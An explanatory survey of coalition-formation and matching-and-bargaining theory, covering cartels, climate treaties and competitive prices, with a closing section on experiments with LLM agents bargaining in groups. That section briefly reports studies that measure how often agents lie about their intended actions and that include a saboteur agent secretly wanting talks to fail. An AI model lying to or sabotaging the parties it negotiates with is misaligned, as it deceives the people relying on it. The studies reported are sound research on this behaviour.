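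If proposers always preferred productive partners, those partners could be sure of a place in the coalition and would demand more than the extra 0.1. In Loeper (2026), a later summary of the same work, they limit their demands because they fear exclusion from a future coalition.

Casas and colleagues find that, if there are enough productive members to meet the quota, proposers exclude some of them whenever Y/η is above n(1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, this threshold is 0.56 for five legislators and 11.2 for 101, so larger legislatures are less prone to excluding productive members at a given level of patience. As δ approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero for a legislature of any size. The quota doesn't affect the threshold, but a higher quota can lead proposers to replace productive members with unproductive ones.

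### Can a procedure justify any solution?

A sceptic can object that a clever enough theorist could find a procedure for any solution. A small change to Hart and Mas-Colell's rules illustrates the problem. Suppose a breakdown sometimes ends the talks with nothing for anyone, instead of removing only the proposer. If the two kinds of breakdown are equally likely, the employer expects 0.483 instead of 0.633. If every breakdown ends the talks, all three parties expect a third. A theorist can therefore produce any expected payoff for the employer between 0.333 and 0.633 by choosing how likely each kind of breakdown is.

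Ju and Vidal-Puga's *Decentralized multilateral bargaining* lists nine earlier papers that derive the Shapley value from bargaining. Most such procedures rely on the risk that the group splits or loses a member. Ju and Vidal-Puga add one that never excludes anybody. Parties arrive in random order, and each either joins a group that has already agreed on a rule or proposes a new rule.

The objection is right that a solution isn't supported just because some procedure produces it. But Nash asked for a model of the negotiation that was "suitable, and convincing", which rules out most invented procedures. An observer can often check the relevant features of a negotiation. If the employer can sign one worker and start production, the case for 0.8 is good. If nothing can start until everyone signs, and the main danger is that one of them gives up, 0.633 is the better guess.

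Some results also hold under different procedures. The per-member condition is the same whether the next proposer is the first party to refuse or one chosen at random. Kawamori (2006), in *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers*, treats these two rules as the extremes of a single model in which the chance of proposing next depends on who refused. An outsider who doesn't know the exact rules can rely more on such a result than on any particular division.

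## When an agreement affects those outside it

A characteristic function isn't enough when an agreement changes what outsiders get, an effect economists call an externality. If some oil producers agree to pump less, the price rises for all producers. If some countries cut their emissions, every country benefits.

A partition function can account for an agreement's effects on parties outside it. A partition sorts all the parties into separate groups, and a partition function v(S, π) gives the worth of each group S in each partition π. This requires far more information as the number of parties grows. Three parties require 10 numbers, compared with 7 if each group had the same worth in every partition, and ten parties require 562,595 instead of 1,023.

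### Three firms that might merge

*A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (Ray and Vohra, 1999) includes an example with three identical firms that sell the same product. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Firms that merge act as a single seller, but merging does not lower their costs.

Suppose that production costs nothing and the price is 1 minus total output. If m groups compete, each produces 1/(m + 1). The price is then also 1/(m + 1), so each group earns 1/(m + 1)².

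| Groups | Profit of each group | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| All three merged | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Two merged, one alone | 1/9 | 1/18 for each merged firm, 1/9 for the other |
| All separate | 1/16 | 1/16 |

Suppose A, B and C have agreed to merge and share the profit equally, and A thinks about leaving. If B and C stayed merged, A would earn 1/9 instead of 1/12. But B and C would then earn only 1/18 each, so they would prefer to split up and earn 1/16 each. A therefore expects to earn only 1/16 by leaving, so it does better to stay.

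What A is worth alone depends on what B and C do, so no single number can describe it. The traditional solution is to assume that B and C do whatever is worst for A. They could flood the market until the price fell to zero, which would make A worth nothing alone, so A should accept any share of the merged profit, however small. Ray and Vohra reject this as absurd because it ignores B and C's own interests.

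### Working backwards from separate parties

Ray and Vohra's *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (1997) builds a general definition on the same reasoning. All the parties start in one group. Some members may leave, and the resulting groups may break up further, but groups never merge or take in new members. Within a group, members can bind one another to any joint plan. Separate groups compete, each doing the best it can given what the others do.

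The definition starts from the partition in which each party is on its own, because single parties can't break up any further. It then considers partitions with larger groups, and finally the single group that includes everyone. At each stage, a departure counts as a threat only if it leads to a stable partition and leaves the parties that started it better off. If other groups must also split, they need their own reasons to do so.

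With three firms, a merger of two that leaves the third separate is unstable. A firm that leaves the full merger can therefore expect only that all three firms will end up separate.

Ray and Vohra find that a cartel of all firms can last when there are two, three, four or nine firms, but not when there are five to eight.

- **Five firms.** Each earns 1/20 in the full cartel. If one leaves, the other four end up in two pairs. A paired firm earns 1/32, more than the 1/36 it would earn if all five were separate, so the break-up stops there. The firm that left earns 1/16, so leaving pays.
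- **Nine firms.** Each earns 1/36 in the full cartel. If one leaves, the break-up continues until there are three pairs and three single firms. The firm that left then earns only 1/49, so it stays. No larger group gains by leaving either.

A full agreement is most stable when the partial agreements that might replace it are unstable. Adding a party can make a partial agreement more or less stable, which is why the full cartel breaks down with five firms but is stable again with nine.

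### Coalitions that form one at a time

*Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (Bloch, 1996) models the offers explicitly. The order of moves is the same as in Chatterjee and colleagues' model, where the first party to refuse makes the next proposal, and parties that reach an agreement leave while the rest keep bargaining. A coalition can't change once it has formed, and its members divide their payoff by a fixed rule, such as equal shares.

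These rules let a firm commit to staying out of a cartel, which changes the result for nine firms. If one firm stays out and the other eight merge, each of the eight earns 1/72. If one of the eight also stays out, the remaining seven prefer to stay separate, and all nine firms earn 1/100. The eight therefore merge, and the first firm earns 1/9.

Under the 1997 definition, the same cartel of eight would break up. A member could leave and expect the process to stop at three pairs and three single firms, where it would earn 1/49. In Bloch's game, firms that haven't yet agreed on anything have no pairs to fall back on, and they wouldn't choose to form any.

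Salant, Switzer and Reynolds had shown in 1983 that a merger in this kind of market is profitable only if it includes about 80% of the firms. In Bloch's game, firms stay out one after another until the rest are just numerous enough to gain from merging. The cartel's size is the first whole number above

n + 3/2 − √(n + 5/4).

With 100 firms, 92 merge and eight stay out. Each outsider earns 92 times as much as a cartel member.

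In Ray and Vohra's 1999 model, the parties also bargain over the division. When the firms are identical and patient, this bargaining leads cartel members to divide the profit almost equally, as Bloch had assumed. All the firms form a single cartel if there are four or fewer, and at least one stays out if there are more.

Assuming a fixed rule for dividing gains can be misleading when the parties differ. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, A and B make 3 together, all three parties make 4, and no other coalition makes anything. A and B can get about 1.5 each without C. If C proposes first, it can offer them 1.5 each and keep 1. If the rules required equal shares, C could offer them only 1.33 each, and they would refuse.

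### Free riding on emission cuts

In the three-firm example, the other two firms won't stay together after one leaves. A public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, can give the remaining parties a reason to stay together. Ray and Vohra describe three parties that get 1 each if they all cooperate and nothing if they all act separately. If one leaves, it gets 2, and the other two get 0.25 each by continuing to cooperate. A party can leave safely because the other two have no reason to split.

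*Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) studies regions that reduce pollution. A region that provides z units of pollution control pays z²/2, and every region gains z. A region acting alone provides one unit. A coalition of s regions counts the benefit to all its members, so each member provides s units.

With four regions:

- If all four cooperate, they provide 16 units. Each pays 8 and is left with 8.
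- If one stays out, the four provide 10 units in total. The outsider pays 0.5 and is left with 9.5, while the other three pay 4.5 each and are left with 5.5.

The remaining three stay together, because a region that left them would also get 5.5. The first region to act therefore stays out. (Ray and Vohra show that the result doesn't depend on how this tie breaks.)

With five regions, full cooperation returns, and each region gets 12.5. If one left, the other four would split into a group of three and a single region, and the one that left would get only 10.5. The numbers of regions that allow full cooperation are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20 and so on, with growing gaps between them.

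The exact numbers depend on the model. In the main public-good example in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, everyone cooperates only when the number of parties is a power of 2.

#### What a leaver expects of the others

Other economists had used simpler assumptions about what happens when a party leaves an agreement. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) assumed that the remaining parties would stay together, while Chander and Tulkens (1997) assumed that they would all separate. The table applies these assumptions, and Ray and Vohra's, to 100 regions in the pollution model. The first row allows only one agreement, with every outsider acting alone.

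| What a leaver expects the others to do | Coalitions that form | Share of the greatest possible total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stay together | One coalition of 3, 97 separate regions | 2% |
| Regroup in their own interests | Coalitions of 74, 20 and 5, one separate region | 77% |
| All separate | One coalition of 100 | 100% |

In the first row, a member that leaves a coalition of s members saves (s² − 1)/2 in costs, while total pollution control falls by 2(s − 1). The member is better off leaving whenever s is above 3, however many regions there are.

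In the second row, the separate region gets 5,901.5, while each member of the largest coalition gets 3,164. Under full cooperation everyone would get 5,000.

Large groups often fall short of full agreement, but Ray and Vohra also prove limits on how badly cooperation can fail. The largest coalition always includes more than half of the regions. At most seven coalitions can form among 100 regions, and at most ten among 1,000. With these costs, the total payoff is always more than a third of the maximum.

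#### Climate treaties

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. No other country left during the first absence. That fits the assumption that the others stay together, but it is weak evidence because countries choose their own targets under the agreement and face no penalty for missing them, so they give up little by staying.

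The Kyoto Protocol is closer to the models because its targets were binding. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The countries with targets for 2013–2020 produced only about 15% of world emissions, partly because developing countries had no targets.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It restricts members' trade with outsiders in the substances it controls, so a country that stays out loses some trade even though it still benefits from the others' efforts. A treaty can therefore make free riding less attractive by changing what outsiders get.

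### When renegotiation repairs the loss

All these losses depend on the parties being unable to renegotiate. When one of four regions stays out, the total payoff is 26, while full cooperation would bring 32. The three members could offer the outsider 14 to join and keep 6 each, which would leave all four better off.

But as Ray and Vohra point out, the regions can reach the efficient agreement only after an inefficient arrangement has formed. In any initial agreement among all four, at least one region gets 8 or less, and it can get at least 9.5 by committing to stand alone. The outsider keeps much of the gain from the later agreement.

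Renegotiation may also come too late. A region might stay outside an agreement and build factories without pollution controls. If a later agreement would require tearing them down, the inefficient arrangement could last. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, notes that a 2006 model by Bloch and Gomes also produces inefficiency when coalitions can take irreversible actions.

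Choosing proposers at random doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome if coalitions are final. Montero proves that agreement is immediate whenever merging never lowers the merging groups' combined payoff, but the outcome can still be inefficient. In the three-party public-good example, the first party drawn stands alone and gets 2. The other two get 0.25 each, so the three parties together get 2.5 out of a possible 3.

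The result changes if parties can't commit to standing alone. In Gomes (1999), *A Theory of Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions*, three parties keep negotiating as long as they can gain from a deal. In the same public-good example, a party that hopes to get 2 must wait for the other two to form a coalition without it. That coalition would make 0.5 alone and get half of the 0.5 gained by bringing in the third party later, for a total of 0.75. The two can expect 2 between them from an agreement among all three, so they have no reason to form a pair first. Gomes proves that the stationary equilibrium outcome is unique and efficient, so here each party expects 1.

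Gomes's result also requires rules that let a proposer buy out one party whether or not the other accepts. If both parties must accept every joint offer, costly delay can arise, much as it can when a project needs every owner's consent.

Whether members can leave an agreement also matters. Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition formation with binding agreements*, assume that an agreement can change only with the consent of everyone who signed it. They prove that the parties eventually reach an efficient outcome when there are no externalities, and they prove a general efficiency result for three parties when there are.

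Montero contrasts such models with one by Gomes and Jehiel (2005), in which coalitions can break up. This difference might matter in the four-region example. Suppose the outsider joins in return for 14, leaving the others with 6 each. If members can still leave, one of those three could do so and demand 14 in turn. The outsider gave up its bargaining advantage when it joined, and as Ray and Vohra observe, that advantage may pass to someone else.

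## Many small bargains: when large markets reach competitive prices

The agreements discussed so far have covered a whole group or a coalition within it. In a market for houses or used cars, thousands of people may be bargaining at once, but each deal needs only one buyer and one seller. The other traders still affect the deal, because either side can walk away and look for someone else.

The competitive price, also called the market-clearing price, is the price at which sellers want to sell exactly as many units as buyers want to buy. Suppose 100 sellers each have one unit, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 200 buyers each want one unit, with values spread evenly over the same range. At a price of p, 100p sellers want to sell and 200(1 − p) buyers want to buy, so the competitive price is 2/3. If every seller instead has a cost of 0 and every buyer values the good at 1, the 200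 buyers compete for 100 units and the competitive price is 1. If there were more sellers than buyers, the competitive price would be 0, and with equal numbers any price from 0 to 1 would clear the market.

This definition leaves out how traders arrive at the price. In matching-and-bargaining models, prices come from many two-party negotiations. In the basic version, buyers and sellers meet in random pairs each round, and one member of each pair, chosen at random, proposes a price. If the other accepts, they trade and leave the market. Otherwise, both search again in the next round. Economists have used these models to study whether prices become competitive as the loss from waiting approaches zero.

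### A steady market

Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1985), in *Equilibrium in a Market with Sequential Bargaining*, studied a market in a steady state. Suppose all B buyers value the good at 1, all S sellers have a cost of 0, and new traders immediately replace each pair that leaves. Let b and s be the payoffs a buyer and a seller expect at the start of a round.

1. A pair that fails to agree can look forward to δb and δs. Trading creates 1, so agreeing now gains them 1 − δb − δs in total. The proposer takes this whole gain, and each of the two is equally likely to propose.
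2. Every meeting therefore gives buyers and sellers the same expected gain. Added up over all meetings, the two sides get equal totals, so Bb = Ss.
3. As δ approaches 1, the gain from agreeing now instead of later shrinks to zero, so b + s approaches 1.

Together these give a price of

B/(B + S).

With 200 buyers and 100 sellers, the price is 0.667, below the competitive price of 1. With 101 buyers and 100 sellers, it is 0.502. In the first market, a buyer waits longer than a seller for another meeting, which weakens the buyer's bargaining position. But newcomers keep arriving, so a patient buyer who walks away is almost sure to trade eventually and doesn't need to pay 1.

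The price also depends on how often each side proposes, even when waiting barely reduces traders' payoffs. A formula in *Bargaining in Stationary Networks* (Manea, 2011) implies that if sellers are q times as likely to propose as buyers, the price is qB/(qB + S). With 200 buyers and 100 sellers, making buyers twice as likely to propose lowers the price from 0.667 to 0.5.

### Counting the traders present or the newcomers

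Douglas Gale disputed that this price is uncompetitive. If each of the 100 sellers meets a buyer every round, 100 pairs trade and leave, and 100 new buyers and 100 new sellers replace them. Because the newcomers include as many buyers as sellers, any price from 0 to 1, including 0.667, clears the market among them. The price looks too low only when compared with supply and demand in the stock of traders, the 200 buyers and 100 sellers present at any one time.

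Gale's 1987 model takes the flow of newcomers as given and lets the stock of traders adjust. *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining Games* (Lauermann 2011) sets out a similar model, but replaces discounting with a small chance each round that traders who fail to trade give up. The table applies this model to identical buyers and sellers who are equally likely to propose.

| Chance of giving up each round | 200 buyers and 100 sellers arrive: buyers present | Average price | 101 buyers and 100 sellers arrive: buyers present | Average price |
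|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 | 0.846 | 110 | 0.521 |
| 1% | 10,100 | 0.981 | 200 | 0.664 |
| 0.1% | 100,100 | 0.998 | 1,100 | 0.916 |

Each round, all 100 new sellers trade, but some buyers don't. As buyers become less likely to give up, more of them accumulate, until each has little chance of meeting a seller and the price approaches 1. Rubinstein and Wolinsky's formula still works if B is the number of accumulated buyers. One surplus buyer per hundred sellers is enough to bring the price to 1 eventually, but traders must lose far less by waiting than when buyers outnumber sellers two to one.

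Lauermann reports two arguments Gale made for using the flow. First, in many real markets the stock depends on how people bargain, so it can't be a starting point for the theory. Second, in Gale's model, the newcomers are the only supply and demand that bargaining doesn't affect. Using the flow seems right for housing, where the number of unsold homes depends on the prices sellers ask. A fixed stock suits a market hall with a limited number of stalls, where a new seller moves in as soon as an old one leaves.

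The competitive result also extends beyond a single good. In Gale's 1986 model, people meet in pairs to trade bundles of several goods. As Binmore and colleagues present the result, everyone leaves with a bundle they would have chosen at a single set of market-clearing prices. *Sequential Bargaining as a Noncooperative Foundation for Walrasian Equilibrium* (McLennan and Sonnenschein, 1991) reaches the same conclusion under weaker assumptions for a market with a steady flow of newcomers.

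### What convergence requires

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik showed in 1971 that a feasible outcome in this kind of market is competitive exactly when each buyer-seller pair gets at least what the two could gain by trading with each other. The core requires the same thing. With 200 identical buyers and 100 identical sellers, the sellers therefore get all the gains from trade, just as a single buyer facing two sellers does.

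In a market with random meetings, this test is too strict because people who trade quickly are hard to find, so a seller may never meet the buyer who would pay the most. Lauermann (2013), the published version of the same work, replaces the test with conditions that economists can often check without solving the whole model. As waiting costs vanish, a feasible outcome becomes competitive if and only if the other four conditions in the table hold.

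| Condition | What it requires as waiting costs vanish | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | As many buyers trade as sellers, and buyers pay in total what sellers receive | Taking a constantly replenished stock as the whole market |
| Monotonicity | Buyers with higher values and sellers with lower costs are at least as likely to trade | Little, since it essentially follows from the others |
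| No rent extraction | If one buyer is sure to trade, a buyer who values the good at 0.1 more gets 0.1 more, and similarly for sellers | Sellers who see each buyer's value and make every offer |
| Availability | Traders who aren't sure to trade are easy to meet | Traders who stay away because they expect nobody else to come |
| Weak pairwise efficiency | A buyer and a seller who are both easy to meet expect at least as much in total as they would gain by trading together | Simultaneous price offers, or punishment for past behaviour |

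Rubinstein and Wolinsky's market fails the first condition if the benchmark is the stock of traders currently in the market. The 200 buyers expect 1/3 each and the 100 sellers expect 2/3 each, for a total of about 133. Trades among these buyers and sellers can create a surplus of only 100, so the other 33 depends on newcomers.

#### When sellers make every offer

In one of Lauermann's examples, scaled up here, 200 sellers with a cost of 0 arrive each round, along with 100 buyers who value the good at 1 and 100 who value it at 0.1. At a competitive price, which is at most 0.1, everyone trades. But if sellers make every offer and know each buyer's value, they always ask for 1. The high-value buyers pay it because every other seller would ask the same. Half of the sellers eventually find such a buyer, so a seller expects to earn 0.5 and won't sell to a low-value buyer for 0.1. This remains true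 however little traders lose by waiting.

Letting buyers make even a few of the offers changes this. A patient high-value buyer can then refuse to pay 1 and wait for a turn to propose, when it needs to offer the seller only what waiting is worth to the seller. Sellers therefore gain almost nothing by trading now instead of later. If the price is above zero, waiting can be this good for sellers only if nearly all of them are sure to trade eventually. For that to happen, they must also sell to low-value buyers, at a price of 0.1 or less.

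Hiding buyers' values can also help, although private information usually makes bargaining less efficient. Lauermann shows that if values and costs are spread continuously, prices become competitive even when sellers make every offer, as long as sellers can't see what the good is worth to each buyer. A buyer with a high value can then act like a lower-value buyer who is sure to trade, and so pay the same price and keep the difference.

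#### When traders get stuck at the wrong price

Suppose 100 buyers and 100 sellers arrive each round, with values and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The competitive price is 0.5. When a pair meets, the seller names an asking price and the buyer simultaneously names a maximum. Suppose also that everyone expects a price of 0.7. The 70 sellers with costs below 0.7 then ask for 0.7, and the 30 buyers with values above 0.7 offer up to 0.7. The other buyers offer 0 because they don't expect to trade.

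A seller with a cost of 0.1 then sells with probability 3/7 and has an expected profit of 0.257, while a buyer with a value of 0.6 expects no gain. Trading with each other would give them a combined gain of 0.5. But the buyer has no reason to name a higher maximum when every seller asks for at least 0.7, and the seller has no reason to ask for less when such buyers offer 0. If buyers could see the asking price before deciding, the seller could ask for 0.59 and sell.

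Memory can also keep prices away from the competitive level. Binmore and colleagues describe a result by Rubinstein and Wolinsky for a finite number of traders who don't discount the future. Any price can be an equilibrium if the traders know everything that has happened in the market, or even if they remember only their own past meetings. McLennan and Sonnenschein likewise show that their competitive result depends on traders being unable to observe their partners' past behavior.

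In the Baron–Ferejohn model, members of larger groups can be less patient and still support arbitrary divisions. In a very large anonymous market, by contrast, punishments fail because a trader almost never meets the same partner again, or anyone who has dealt with that partner. Lauermann notes that Gale and Hamid Sabourian also ruled out the uncompetitive equilibria by assuming that traders prefer simple strategies.

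### When some traders can't meet

Distance, regulation or incompatible products may prevent some buyers and sellers from dealing with one another. Manea represents these limits as a network in which only linked traders can meet. Each round, one link is drawn at random, one of the two traders proposes, and newcomers take the places of any pair that agrees. Each position in the network has a unique equilibrium payoff at every discount factor, even without assuming stationary play.

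Suppose sellers A and B have costs of 0, and buyers C, D and E value the good at 1. The table gives prices for very patient traders. The first two rows are Manea's example, and the last two add a trader to it.

| Who can trade | Price for C | Price for D | Price for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with C, D and E; B with D and E | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A with C, D and E; B with E only | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
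| The same, plus a new seller who can reach only C | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The second row, plus a new buyer who can reach only A | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

In the second row, C and D can buy only from A. Each trade gives its two sides equal expected gains, as in Rubinstein and Wolinsky's market, so A's payoff equals those of C and D combined. If A's price is p, then p = 2(1 − p), so p = 2/3. B and E split their surplus equally. A and E could still trade, but A can get 2/3 from C or D, and E can get 1/2 from B. These add up to more than 1, so once δ is above about 0.96, A and E turn each other down and the market splits in two despite the link between them.

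For larger networks, Manea's method first finds the group of buyers with the fewest reachable sellers per buyer. If the group's b buyers can reach only s sellers, those sellers charge b/(b + s). The method then removes these buyers and sellers and repeats the step with the remaining traders. In the first row, all three buyers share two sellers and pay 3/5.

A buyer linked to many sellers can still pay a high price. In another of Manea's examples, each of four sellers has two buyers who can reach nobody else, and a ninth buyer can reach all four sellers. By this method, all nine buyers pay 9/13, or 0.692. The ninth buyer's extra links don't get it a lower price because every seller also has two captive buyers.

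However, a market can have a single price even if some buyers can't reach every seller. Manea shows that if there are twice as many buyers as sellers, everyone pays the same price exactly when the buyers can be divided up so that each seller gets two buyers it is linked to.

### When nobody replaces those who leave

Suppose employers A and B each want to hire one worker, the only workers are C and D, and no one else will arrive. A and C can make 1 together, B and D can make 1, A and D can make 1.2, and B and C can make nothing. Total output is highest, at 2, when A hires C and B hires D. Each round, one of the three productive pairs meets at random, and one of the two proposes a split.

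When everyone is very patient, there is an equilibrium in which whichever pair meets first agrees. Before the first meeting, A and D expect 0.583 each, or 1.167 in total, so they accept a joint surplus of 1.2 if they meet. They meet first a third of the time, and then B and C make no trade and 0.8 of surplus is lost.

A and D would like to use each other as alternatives while bargaining with C and B. But if D leaves with B, A can get only 0.5 from C, so A works with D while it still can. If A and D could make less than 1 together, they would turn each other down because each could expect 0.5 from its better partner, and the market would reach the best matching.

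The loss can arise even when every linked pair can produce the same amount, as in Abreu and Manea's *Bargaining and efficiency in networks*, where nobody replaces those who leave. For many networks, every equilibrium in which strategies depend only on who remains is inefficient, even when the players are patient. Manea adds that if strategies can also depend on past behaviour, every network has an equilibrium that becomes efficient as the players grow more patient. Such strategies can help people wait for the right partner here, whereas in Rubinstein and Wolinsky's finite market they could support any price.

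### Extra sellers and extra signatures

Adding sellers helps a buyer who needs only one of them. In Rubinstein and Wolinsky's market, a buyer gets 3/4 of the surplus when there are three sellers for every buyer, and 10/11 when there are ten. But extra landowners hurt a buyer who needs every owner's land for a project. In one version of Miceli and Segerson's model, each additional owner halves the buyer's share.

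Private information also causes less inefficiency in these markets than in Mailath and Postlewaite's large groups, where everyone must consent. In Lauermann's market, a seller who asks for too much loses only the current buyer. Both can try someone else in the next round, so they lose little from the mistake when the loss from waiting is small.

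## AI agents bargaining in groups

Companies have begun to use large language models (LLMs) in talks with suppliers. To study how LLMs bargain, researchers assign each party's role to a separate copy of a model. Each copy receives the rules and its own payoffs, then writes offers, arguments and votes.

An experiment on how group size affects AI bargaining has to vary the number of agents while keeping the quota and the degree of conflict between their interests the same. It should then vary the quota and the conflict separately. If the agents' interests don't conflict, a failure to agree shows poor coordination and is not evidence about holding out. In experiments with people, Miller and Vanberg varied both group size and quota and found more failures to agree in larger groups, but no AI experiment appears to have varied both.

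The results also depend on the AI model, and most of the experiments used small or older models. Mistakes should cause fewer failures as models improve, but failures caused by holding out may persist, because bargaining theory predicts them even for perfectly rational parties.

### Group size

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) varied the number of agents in a game with no conflict of interest. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to care which number the group chose. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds, all the agents then held the same number, and that number was one of the starting numbers.

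The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16, and most failures were timeouts. The choice of model made a larger difference. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The wording of the instructions mattered about as much as group size. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs without a warning about possible saboteurs and 59.1% with one, although no saboteurs were present.

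A simple convention, such as adopting the lowest starting number, would solve this task in two rounds for a group of any size, so the decline reflects the models' failure to find one. Stronger current systems may not fail in this way. The trend may also not continue beyond 16 agents. In a different coordination game, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that the effect of group size is non-linear and differs between models.

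*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) includes conflicts of interest, but it measures lying instead of agreement. Agents running nine models announced what they would do before choosing an action, in three games with three to ten players. The rate of lying shows no consistent trend with group size. In one game, where diners choose between cheap and expensive meals and split the bill equally, the rate varies by only 4.2 percentage points across group sizes. According to the paper, this is because extra players don't change which kinds of lies are possible in these games. In bargaining, by contrast, an extra party can change how much a proposer must offer for a vote, or add another veto.

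*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether larger groups of AI agents reach agreement less often. It varies the number of agents, up to ten, and the degree of competition in games about allocating items, negotiating a treaty and setting a shared budget. Across more than 5,000 games and 30 models, more capable agents increased the total gains but also took more from weaker counterparts. That finding concerns capability and doesn't settle the question about group size. The clearest evidence that larger groups agree less often still comes from a task in which the agents had nothing to bargain over.

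### Markets of AI agents

In *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), AI buyers and sellers negotiated over shop goods, taxi rides, food deliveries and apartment rentals. A deal covered the price and other terms, such as delivery speed or lease length. Changing the price only moves money between the two sides, but they value the other terms differently, so well-chosen terms increase the total gain.

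The table gives the average quality of the outcomes on a scale with a maximum of 100.

| Model | Points lost in larger markets | One buyer and one seller | Several buyers or sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.7 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.7 | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.7 | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 11.5 | 31.5 | 20.0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 36.4 | 30.7 |

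The agents seldom failed to agree. Between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model. But on average, their deals captured only 57% to 67% of the largest possible gain.

The lower scores in larger markets may exaggerate how much worse the agents bargained. For a deal in the first round, the score is

20 + 320 × (buyer's share) × (seller's share),

where each share is a fraction of the largest possible gain. An even split of the whole gain scores 100, while a 90:10 split scores 48.8. Yet competition should produce lopsided splits. When one buyer faces several identical sellers, the core gives the buyer everything, and that outcome would score only 20. In larger markets, the score also compares each deal with the best pairing available anywhere in the market. Two traders with less to gain from each other would therefore score lower even if they bargained perfectly.

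The evidence is mixed on whether current frontier systems cope well with extra traders. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost very little in the larger markets, but the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, lost 6.7 points.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with people. Groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently, and a trade needed the consent of only one other player. In the medium-difficulty version, AI groups achieved up to 62% of the largest possible gain and human groups 59%.

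GPT-4o and people reached similar totals in different ways. GPT-4o made generous offers that other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted, while people proposed trades that looked fairer but were refused more often. Groups of purpose-built statistical programs did best, achieving up to 80% of the possible gain with self-interested offers that the others often rejected. GPT-4o and the other model in the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so newer models may not concede as readily.

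### Majority rule and unanimity

Fuad Ali (not the Ali who studied predictable proposers) compared voting rules in groups of three in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026). Copies of GPT-4.1 represented three constituencies, and each was told to get the best payoff for its own constituency. After some initial proposals, one representative chose a final plan from a list of eight, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each constituency got a fallback payoff.

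In 12 of the games, the three constituencies' interests conflicted, and exactly one plan in each would make all three better off than the fallback. Ali ran each game in two versions, giving 24 final votes under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each left one constituency worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone.

A rational proposer who knew the payoffs could get a plan passed under either rule. Under unanimity, it would expect any representative whose constituency stood to lose to vote no, so it would offer the one plan that benefited everyone. The GPT-4.1 proposers offered that plan in only two of 24 cases, so most of the failures under unanimity began with a poor choice of proposal.

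#### Showing how many would gain

Ali then ran a simpler game under unanimity with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model. The proposer chose from four plans, including the fallback. Before the proposer chose, the party that would lose from the proposer's favourite plan publicly asked for a different one. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer | Party making the request | Third party | Number that gain |
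|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Proposer's favourite | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The proposer offered its favourite plan. The party that had made the request would have lost 9 points under it, so it voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer ended up with 41 points when it could have had 57 from the other compromise.

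In each of 60 games, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, the same request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw the counts in the last column of the table. Proposers reached a deal that benefited everyone in 31 of the 60 games with the counts, compared with 6 without them. The voters never saw the counts, so the improvement came entirely from what the proposers offered. Voters approved all 37 offers that would benefit everyone, and the party that stood to lose vetoed the other 83.

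The counts may have helped because they replaced several comparisons with a single number that the proposer could match to the three votes it needed. The results with counts don't show that the proposers had begun to think about how the others would vote, because a proposer choosing at random would have offered a plan that benefited everyone half the time, about as often as they did. A proposer seeking the highest payoff for its own side would always have chosen the compromise that favoured that side, but the proposers did so in only 14 of the 31 successful games.

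Current frontier systems may not make this mistake, because working out which plans can pass only requires comparing a few two-digit numbers. But even with better reasoning, two parties can still use majority rule to gain at the expense of the third.

### When one party wants the talks to fail

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied negotiations among five parties. They adapted the game from *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), an earlier experiment with LLM negotiators. The parties negotiated over five issues with four options each, which allows 1,024 deals. They took turns making proposals for up to 15 rounds, and the first proposal to reach the quota of four votes became the agreement. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail.

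If that party always votes no, a quota of four out of five requires all four others to vote yes, so each of them has a veto. Every game had a deal that was at least as good as the fallback for each of the four, so they could have agreed without the fifth vote.

The table shows how often they did. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the problem at length before answering. The last column is calculated from the other two and leaves out agreements in which a party accepted less than its own fallback.

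| Model | Games that ended in agreement | Agreements in which a party accepted less than its fallback | Games that ended in a sound agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0% | 47.0% |
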